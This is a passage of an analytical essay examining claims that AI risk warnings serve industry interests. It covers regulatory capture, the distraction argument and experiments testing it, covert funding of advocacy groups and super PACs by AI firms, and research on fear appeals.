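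The rules may still burden the smallest companies they cover more than the largest. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose revenue Kahn reports was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. This gives larger companies a real advantage, but a cost of 1% of revenue is unlikely to keep a serious competitor out of the market.

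The charge is more plausible as a claim that Anthropic sought an advantage over its large rivals. Anthropic had first published a safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring every big developer to publish one would require little new work from it and might embarrass a less careful competitor. But OpenAI and Google had also published policies, which limits how much Anthropic could gain.

Anthropic's objections to SB 1047 also count against this version. Amodei explained in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the bill's precise tests had seemed too rigid and likely to go out of date. A company trying to burden its rivals would have liked rigid tests, although one that wanted less work for itself would also have objected to them. Amodei also said that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".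 The exemption may therefore be partly a defence against accusations from people like Sacks, but it still protects start-ups.

Sceptics can reply that legislators may lower the thresholds later, or that a modest reporting law will lead to a licensing agency. Both are possible, and Yandle would have expected established companies to try to influence such changes. But these are predictions about future laws, whereas Sacks accused Anthropic of already damaging start-ups.

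Anthropic's record on pre-emption is more awkward. It opposed the ten-year freeze, and CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Amodei asked in June 2025 for federal transparency rules instead. He has long preferred one national standard to many state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden many of those laws, including some that may have been stricter. A large company that operates in every state has an obvious interest in a single standard. But if this is capture, the company is seeking fewer rules, and frightening legislators is an unlikely way to persuade them to regulate less.

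### The distraction argument

*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, describes two political suspicions about technology executives. Jones writes that people start to suspect regulatory capture when executives call for regulation. If the same executives talk about extinction, people may conclude that they are covering up everyday harms such as copyright theft, bias and environmental damage, a suspicion known as the distraction argument.

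Calo made a version of this argument in 2023, after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He thought most of the signatories were sincere, but argued that discussing a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than correcting biased software or compensating people who lose their jobs. Asked why the public can't worry about both, he answered that "money and attention are finite". A *Nature* editorial took a similar position, calling fearmongering about existential risk unhelpful. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic paper, quotes the editorial and disputes it.

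Calo also predicted that efforts to prevent extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, a "pittance" compared with the cost of dealing with present harms. If the spending was as small as he predicted, concern about extinction can't have diverted much money, so his argument has to rest on attention and political will, which are harder to measure.

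Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies turn public debate towards future risks.
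- It leads politicians to focus their bills on what AI may do in future.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion is that it does distract them.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of existential risk does, since it excited investors and also alarmed people who worried about extinction. AI executives have great influence on policy, but so do executives in many other industries, and those in tobacco and energy used their influence to play risks down.

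One analysis found little evidence that companies keep steering the conversation to the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Later that year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If true, this would be hard to reconcile with a desire to draw attention to danger. Politicians also addressed current problems. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar issues in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

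The second premise also fails in their view, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They accept that some distraction may occur. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might help with discrimination but do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with limited time would have to choose. But they consider the argument as a whole largely unsupported.

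Some of the paper's examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Newsom's veto shows that the warnings didn't get the bill into law, but not what California's legislators would otherwise have done with the months they spent on it. One apology from Google doesn't show what its executives would rather discuss. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. He therefore has an interest in the conclusion, though anyone can check the examples.

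They also chose a version of the argument that is harder to defend than Calo's. His depends only on the claim that people who spend more time on extinction spend less on present harms, and doesn't require executives to dominate anything.

### Three experiments on individual concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. In 2024, they ran one in February with 3,000 Americans, one in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one in June with 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Nobody could take part twice.

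Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be if they happened. The third experiment included all three ratings.

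Headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms. The third experiment showed a smaller increase, which could have been due to chance.

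People were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In the third experiment, participants rated these harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, which is a little surprising because existential harms include the end of humanity.

One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. After they corrected for testing so many, the p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a result, was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

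The third experiment repeated the measurement and found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among people like these Americans. Still, the results of the second and third experiments differ by more than chance would usually explain. This might be because half the people in the second experiment were British, or because each of them rated only one immediate harm instead of several.

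The design also leaves out part of Calo's argument. The control group read nothing, but in a newspaper a story about extinction replaces another story, perhaps one about a hiring program that rejects women. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following years of news coverage. Hoes herself qualified the finding, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

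### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

A person can easily worry about both extinction and biased software, but an editor with one front page, a foundation with a fixed budget or a committee with time for one bill has to choose. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make this argument in reply to Hoes and Gilardi. They accept that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but think the question is still open for the public agenda, research funding and regulators' attention.

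The evidence about institutions is much thinner. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines to support their observation that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. This describes what editors printed, but showing distraction would also require knowing what they left out, or whether reporting on bias and surveillance fell as reporting on extinction rose. Google searches offer a rough substitute, and Swoboda and colleagues report that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while concern about extinction increased. They add that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. Those organisations might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it is equally possible that the alarm brought new donors to the whole field.

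Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the most detailed case about governments in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. He notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. She afterwards pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

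The order of these events fits his theory, but little else connects them. Industry complaints about the cost of the AI Act would be enough to explain why the Commission wanted to weaken it. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 also still covered present harms, with rules for software that screens job applicants, for example. Legislators had kept these rules when they added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

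Kayser-Bril suspects that AI executives talk about the future deliberately, though he doubts they agreed to do so at a secret meeting. He thinks they probably saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. His best evidence of a motive is that warning about future harm carries less legal risk than admitting present harm. When Meta and YouTube were in court in 2026 over allegedly addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence of harm was too weak, much as tobacco companies once did. But an executive who says that AI may one day kill everyone admits nothing for which a court could award damages today. Meta is a poor example of a company that uses extinction to change the subject, however, because Mark Zuckerberg has dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as hysterical.

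Campaigners for safety rules don't seem to find that discussing present harms distracts people from catastrophe, or the reverse. The script that Engagious recommended uses present harms to lead up to catastrophe. That may be only a tactic, but it would work poorly if audiences could care about only one kind of harm.

A British decision comes closer to real displacement of work on current harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had a limited staff, and its narrower focus was a loss for people who worry about biased software. Even so, its new priorities included fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse, which were already harming people.

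## Hidden sponsors and front groups

A front group is an organisation that appears independent but hides who funds or directs it. The churches in Bruce Yandle's story would have been front groups if the bootleggers had secretly paid for the Baptists' sermons, but the bootleggers never paid them. Many people who call AI risk warnings covert promotion suspect an arrangement like this. That suspicion is easier to check than one about Dario Amodei's private intentions, because the arrangement requires payments, which usually leave records.

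### Who paid and who decided

A good way to judge whether an organisation is a front group is to ask whether its audience could have found out who paid for its message and who decided what it would say. Taking a company's money isn't enough on its own. Funding and control both matter, because a company can finance a group without controlling it, or give it very little money but have lawyers write its statements.

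A charity that names a corporate donor on its website passes the test. It may still go easy on the donor, but readers know to watch for that. A coalition whose members want the same thing for different reasons also passes if they say who they are. The laureates and AI entrepreneurs who signed the MisAnthropic Statement were an odd combination, but they all signed names that readers could look up.

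Philanthropic grants are harder to judge, because a foundation may publish a grant that the grantee's audience never hears about. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was financing fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics disliked the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and its concern with existential risk. The funding is a reason to read an adviser's memos carefully, but it is a poor reason to call Horizon a front group, because Open Philanthropy listed its grants publicly and a senator could find out who was paying the adviser.

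### A child-safety coalition that OpenAI paid for

The clearest case of concealment involved harm to children, not extinction. In late 2025 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, were preparing rival California ballot measures on children's use of chatbots. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, and that critics thought the company wanted to block stronger protections. On 9 January 2026 they merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the partnership publicly and named OpenAI in the headline.

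A political committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition campaigned for these rules. OpenAI reportedly pledged $10 million to it, though it is unclear how much the company has paid. An early record of OpenAI's role is its *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign finance form that the company's lawyer Ann O'Leary signed on 22 January. The committee's registered name on the form includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI".

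The dispute began when the coalition asked child-safety organisations for their support. The San Francisco Standard reported that many of them did not realise they were dealing with OpenAI. According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarises the newspaper's findings, neither the coalition's messages nor its website mentioned the company. Mysterium VPN, whose software people can use to get around age checks, describes the same reporting slightly differently. It says that a flyer attached to the February emails did mention OpenAI, in legally required small print, but that the mention was gone by March.

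The French article *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge* reports that at least two organisations left the coalition after learning who was paying for it. One non-profit leader told the Standard that it was "a very grimy feeling", but did not accuse anyone of outright lying. Coalition members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on AI and children's safety. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the emails left out OpenAI's name.

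Whether OpenAI's backing was covert depends on whose knowledge counts. A reporter who searched California's records could find OpenAI in the committee's name. The director of a small charity who read the March email and then looked at the coalition's website would apparently not have seen OpenAI mentioned in either. The coalition wanted to persuade people like her, so its sponsorship counts as covert. Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* calls the coalition a front group and says that lawyers working for OpenAI founded it. If so, OpenAI not only paid for the coalition but also had a large say in what it did.

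OpenAI also had a good deal to gain from the rules. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined other groups in asking the company to withdraw the ballot measure, which they said would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. Gizmodo adds that Sam Altman heads a company that sells age verification, which the measure would have required. Gizmodo has no evidence that this influenced him, and OpenAI would have had enough reason to want the measure anyway.

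This is close to what suspicious listeners imagine. An AI company paid for a group that warned about the dangers of AI, and the people the group approached didn't know about the funding. But the case doesn't fit the distraction argument well, because OpenAI's coalition talked about the harm chatbots do now.

Groups that accept industry money can also criticize the industry. Common Sense Media runs a Youth AI Safety Institute partly funded by the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" and urged OpenAI to stop marketing it to minors. The institute's researchers had posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts, and long conversations about suicide rarely triggered an alert to parents. OpenAI replied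 that most of the testing may have taken place before its parental controls were fully active. The rating came a month after California's governor signed a child-safety law that Common Sense Media had sponsored and OpenAI had endorsed. Even if OpenAI is right about the timing of the tests, a group under the industry's control would hardly have published that rating.

### Influencers who warn about China

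Some paid warnings come from people who want fewer rules on AI. Build American AI is a non-profit that campaigns for federal instead of state regulation. When it launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political committee financed by AI investors and executives. Its connection to the industry has therefore been public from the start.

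WIRED later reported that the group was behind a campaign that paid social media influencers. *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, IBTimes UK's summary of that report, says the campaign encouraged the influencers to promote American AI and to say that China's progress could threaten American jobs, data privacy and national security. The industry's backers would benefit if these AI risk warnings worked, because a politician who fears that China will win the race is less likely to vote for rules that slow American companies down.

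IBTimes UK calls the campaign secret, but whether it was depends on what each influencer told viewers. Axios's earlier description of the group that paid them doesn't inform someone watching a woman in her kitchen worry about Chinese chatbots. Without a clear label, viewers can't allow for the payment, and the video is covert advertising even though the sponsor operates openly everywhere else. American law is of limited help because the Federal Trade Commission's rules on paid endorsements deal with products, not with messages such as warnings about China. An AI safety group that sponsors a YouTuber should also have to label the video clearly, since viewers can't guess that payment either.

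### Leading the Future

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it spends independently of the candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A "social welfare" non-profit, known as a 501(c)(4) after a section of the US tax code, can also take part in politics but doesn't have to name its donors. Critics call these "dark money" groups. Both sides of the AI regulation debate use both kinds of organisation.

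Leading the Future is the largest of the AI super PACs. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) found, using FEC filings, that the PAC's network had received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) also lists the AI company Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among the donors.

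For a while, the committee claimed to have raised more than its filings showed. It told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but NOTUS found only $50.3 million in the committee's early 2026 filing, including $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife. The rest may have been pledges that donors paid later. A gap like this is a good reason to treat a political group's announced budget as promotion until the filing appears.

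Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs. Koltai found that it had given $20 million each to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans. In advertisements that did not mention AI, Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission told voters in Texas that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior".

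The super PAC Leading the Future deliberately left AI out of its campaign messages. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that it was copying the cryptocurrency industry, which had won allies in 2024 by talking about whatever voters cared about. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, defended the practice as an attempt to help a campaign "rather than talking about their own issue all the time". Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said it supported politicians who wanted a "smart national regulatory framework for AI".

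A determined voter in Utah could have found out that Think Big had paid for the advertisement, that Leading the Future had paid Think Big, and that Brockman had paid Leading the Future. All of this was public, so the committee isn't a front group in the strict sense. But nobody watching the advertisement could have guessed that its sponsors were motivated by AI regulation, and knowing this might have changed how viewers responded to it.

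A more serious accusation appeared shortly before the election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the committee had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group believes this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't answer The Intercept's request for comment. If the accusation is correct, voters can't see where some of the money went, although they can see who gave it.

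### Public First Action and Anthropic's gift

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports stricter rules, is the main rival of Leading the Future. It finances super PACs that also tell Democrats and Republicans different things. Koltai found that in Texas, Jobs and Democracy PAC had supported the Democrat Colin Allred and Defending Our Values PAC had supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, again without mentioning AI. Apparently, campaigners who believe that AI threatens everyone also think the issue won't win a congressional seat.

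Anthropic itself announced the $20 million it promised the group in February 2026. By November, Anthropic's total had reached $40 million, according to Koltai. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated its money could not go to elections. A spokesman for the group told CNBC in July that the gift was for educating the public about AI policy. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

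The gift wasn't covert, though it was unpopular with people who dislike corporate money in politics. Restricting it to public education didn't necessarily limit election spending. If Public First Action was going to spend $20 million on public education anyway, the gift freed up that amount for elections. The group had given about $24 million to its three super PACs by the time Koltai examined their filings.

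Nobody outside the group can say exactly whose money that was. Public First Action told CNBC that it had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic. It doesn't name the donors of the other $60 million. Brad Carson, who runs the group, said they included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but voters can't check this. If Anthropic's condition held, unnamed people paid for most of the group's election spending. It is therefore harder for the audience to learn who paid for the main AI safety committee's messages than for those of Leading the Future.

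Build American AI, the non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future, doesn't have to name its donors either. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that it had about $50 million in cash in August 2026, when it began a campaign in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

Employees of the same company may also fund opposing sides. While Brockman was financing Leading the Future, an OpenAI researcher named Cerón Uribe gave at least $428,000 to two super PACs and three candidates on the other side, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026). He said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Anyone who traces a donation to "OpenAI" should therefore name the donor.

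Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's total election spending at more than $180 million, including the money from Anthropic. The centre wants much tighter limits on such spending and thinks sums like this drown out ordinary voters. Yet it describes the spending as an "open effort" to elect helpful candidates. It objects to the size of the donations, and would do so even if every advertisement listed its donors.

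The size of the donations may have defeated their purpose. Sledge counted $21.3 million that the two networks spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York primary. Bores lost, but told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The networks then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election, and campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how much the public disliked it.

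### A group whose funders nobody knows

In March 2026 a new 501(c)(4) called Innovation Council Action said it would spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI policies. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* attributes the group to the AI industry, but also says there is no information about its donors, which undermines that attribution. The industry is an obvious possible funder, since David Sacks welcomed the group and the policies it promotes would suit AI companies, but a rich supporter of the president could have the same aims.

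The group tells people not to be afraid of AI. Popular Information found web pages the group had taken down that called worries about AI's safety, energy use and effect on jobs "hoaxes". If an AI company paid for the pages, they would be covert promotion.

The group may not have had much money to trace. Almost three months after the announcement, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported finding no spending in federal and state records. It also reported that an officer had applied to dissolve the group on 29 April and withdrawn the application 11 minutes later. A spokesperson insisted that earlier reports about the group's spending and structure were accurate. A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to disclose how much it has raised until it files an annual tax return, so until then it can benefit from a reputation for wealth whether or not it has the money.

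### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has made the same kind of accusation against its own critics. In early August 2025 it served two subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on the AI policy non-profit Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. That October, Calvin accused the company of using the law to intimidate him (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Several other small groups that had criticised OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit business also received subpoenas or complaints.

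OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor, and suspected that he or another rival was paying the critics. Ann O'Leary, who would sign the California form five months later, said the critics continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". She wanted to know whether their backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had taken Musk's side early in the lawsuit and that the subpoenas were a normal part of preserving evidence.

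The groups denied any ties to Musk or to Meta. Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, called the suggestion "false and a distraction". OpenAI suspected a link to Musk partly because the chair of another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners said that the street used to be called Tesla Street and that Musk knew nothing about it.

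O'Leary's question was still fair, and for Encode, part of the answer doesn't involve Musk. Encode received a grant from the fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The fund publishes its recommendations, so a lawyer could learn about that connection without serving Calvin with a subpoena.

The subpoenas sought well more than financial information. The Decoder reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, another of the groups, said OpenAI had demanded all of the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. A list of donors would have answered the question about funding. Also demanding to know what critics told reporters makes OpenAI look as if it wants to discourage them, even if its lawyers had a sound reason connected with the Musk case.

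### When audiences learn who paid

Political scientists have tested whether advertisements affect voters differently when voters know who is behind them. In 2015 Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler published an experiment in which advertisements from unknown groups worked better than advertisements from candidates. When the researchers disclosed the group's donors, its advantage disappeared. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky had similarly found in 2013 that people who learned about the donors behind a group's attack on a candidate became more supportive of the candidate.

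These results would explain why political committees choose names like American Mission and Jobs and Democracy. A voter has little reason to discount a message from a group she has never heard of, whereas most people already have an opinion of AI companies, usually a low one. But the researchers showed people the donors' names. A filing that voters would have to look up probably has much less effect, which weakens any defence that the information was "public".

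Attacks on candidates also differ from warnings about a technology. A 2011 experiment by Charles Cho and colleagues is closer to the AI debate. It tested the websites of "astroturf" groups, which companies set up to look like grassroots movements. People who used astroturf websites about global warming became less certain about its causes than people who used grassroots websites. Corporate front groups can apparently create doubt about a real danger. But the two kinds of website made different arguments, so much of the effect may have come from those arguments rather than from companies posing as grassroots groups.

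In the climate debate, fossil fuel companies used front groups to play down the danger of their products. An AI company that did the same would secretly sponsor people who call AI risk a hoax. Someone who looks for hidden sponsors only behind alarming messages could miss this.

### How one exposure can hurt other groups

Suppose the director of a children's charity gets requests from ten coalitions and assumes they are all what they seem. Then she learns that OpenAI secretly sponsored one. She now has reason to think that others may have hidden sponsors too, but she doesn't know which. If checking each one takes an afternoon, she may ignore all ten, including the nine that concealed nothing.

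Research on how distrust spreads from one advertiser to another makes this plausible, but it was about products and may not apply to charities or AI safety groups. At least two organisations left OpenAI's coalition, but this is even weaker evidence because they were reacting to the group that had misled them. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join because he didn't want OpenAI to "write their own rules for how they interact with children". He objected to the sponsor itself, so better disclosure would not have changed his mind.

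Researchers could test this directly by telling half of their participants about the coalition, then showing everyone a warning from an unrelated AI safety group and asking how far they trust it. They could also vary whether the second group lists its donors. If the list protected the group from a loss of trust, disclosing donors would be more useful after a scandal than before it. If it didn't, honest campaigners would lose trust because of OpenAI's emails, whatever they disclosed.

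Some groups could probably answer a charge of hidden sponsorship better than others. Encode can point to a published grant. Public First Action can point to Anthropic's announcement, but it can offer only its own word about the source of most of the money it had raised by June.

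## What frightening messages do to public opinion

People who suspect AI companies or campaigners of using fear to get their way assume that frightening messages change what audiences think or do. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and road safety. A few researchers have recently tested messages about AI.

### How people respond to a threat

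A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing a threat, usually with an action that would reduce it. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, which presented a theory of how people respond to such messages, the extended parallel process model. She wanted it to explain, among other things, why fear appeals fail.

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, explains that people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they consider it no further and the message has no effect. Her example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials advised most households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded because they didn't think radon would harm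 them.

People who feel threatened then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can take it (self-efficacy). If nobody tells them what to do, they rely on their experience and existing beliefs.

If people's sense of efficacy outweighs the threat, they try to control the danger by changing their attitudes, plans or behaviour. If the threat is stronger, they try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny that the danger is serious or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. Witte calls the point where people switch between the two the critical point.

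A more frightening message can be less persuasive. People with moderate confidence in an action become more willing to take it as the threat grows, until the threat seems insurmountable and they give up. Those with no confidence in the action give up straight away.

Witte's theory suggests another reason people call AI risk warnings a marketing stunt. She counts feeling manipulated as a defence against fear, so some people may suspect Evan Hubinger of promoting Anthropic because they would otherwise have to accept that he is right and that they can do nothing about the risk. If so, suspicion should be most common among people who feel both threatened and helpless, but nobody seems to have tested this. People who issue warnings could also use this idea to dismiss every doubt about their motives as a symptom of fear.

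### One warning, with and without an action

Suppose a nurse in Ohio reads a post online saying that AI companies are building machines that could escape our control and kill everyone within ten years. If she thinks this is science fiction, she scrolls on, like the householders who ignored radon. If she believes it, she sees a threat that could hardly be worse and that includes her and her children.

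The post ends there. She can't make the machines safe herself or move somewhere they won't reach, so according to Witte's theory, she will now try to manage her fear instead. She might stop reading about AI, tell herself that the engineers will sort it out, or decide that whoever wrote the post wants attention.

Now suppose the post continues: "On Thursday the state senate votes on a bill to make these companies let outsiders test their most powerful models. Your senator is undecided. Call her office on this number." The nurse can make a phone call, so her self-efficacy is high. Her response efficacy is weaker, because she has to believe that calls sway the senator, that the senator's vote would get the bill passed, and that outside testing would make a catastrophe less likely. If she gives each of these an even chance, the chance that her call helps is about 13%. A smoker thinking about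 quitting has to believe only that it will protect her lungs.

So even a warning that gives the nurse something she can do may leave her feeling that the threat is too big for her. She might do more about a smaller threat. If the post had described a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice, she could have kept her own children off it that evening and also called the senator.

### What hundreds of experiments found

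The largest test of these ideas was *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which combined 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none.

The frightening messages had a modest effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. On average, they moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If people's views follow a bell curve, about 61% of those who saw the message would end up further in that direction than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message did nothing.

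Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could take it. Without that assurance, the effect was still 0.21. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference between moderately and highly frightening messages, although only 21 samples allowed the comparison. Extra fear seems to stop helping at some point, but they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

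Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a much less favourable conclusion two years earlier. They thought flawed methods explained why earlier results were inconsistent, so they counted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, in every combination, and measured what people actually did. Only six studies qualified. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (an effect of 0.71). They concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless a pilot study has shown that the campaign also raises efficacy.

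The two analyses reached different results partly because they measured different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. They also compared messages with and without an assurance, rather than people who feel capable with people who feel helpless. Almost everyone knows how to floss or fasten a seat belt, even when a message leaves out the assurance, but hardly anyone starts out knowing what to do about superintelligence. The objection from Peters and colleagues therefore seems more relevant to AI, although six studies are limited evidence.

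*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two parts of efficacy separately, across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Frightening messages worked better if they told people that the action was effective, but telling people that they were able to take it made no detectable difference. This analysis shares many studies with the 2015 one, which Albarracín also worked on. If the same is true of AI, giving the nurse a reason to think the bill would make AI safer matters more than giving her the phone number, but it is also much harder.

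It is also unclear how often fear changes what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it a flipchart about tetanus with a fear appeal led to no more vaccinations than one without.

Frightening messages do sometimes backfire, even if too rarely to show up in an average. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Researchers are still debating fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, a recent critical article by Kok and colleagues drew seven published comments.

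### From seat belts to legislation

There is good reason to doubt that these results apply to political issues. Someone who quits smoking benefits even if nobody else does, but calling a senator achieves little unless many others call too. Only 13 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples concerned the environment or society. The average effect in these was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45.

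More than half the samples consisted of university students, among whom the average effect was 0.34. Among the general population it was 0.14, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The difference could be due to chance, but the larger figure is not a reliable guide for a campaign aimed at the whole country.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how the source of a warning affects people's response, which matters most to those who suspect a hidden motive. Tannenbaum and colleagues thought a fear appeal from a company might be less effective than one from a respected government institution or a close friend, but they couldn't check this because most of the studies gave too little detail about the source. Many fear appeals are public service announcements, whose sponsors have nothing to sell.

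Success is also hard to define. Witte described angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling their fear, and so as a failure of communication. For a group that wants the reactor closed, those protests would be the goal of the message. A researcher who applied Witte's categories to AI warnings might therefore record a successful campaign as one that backfired.

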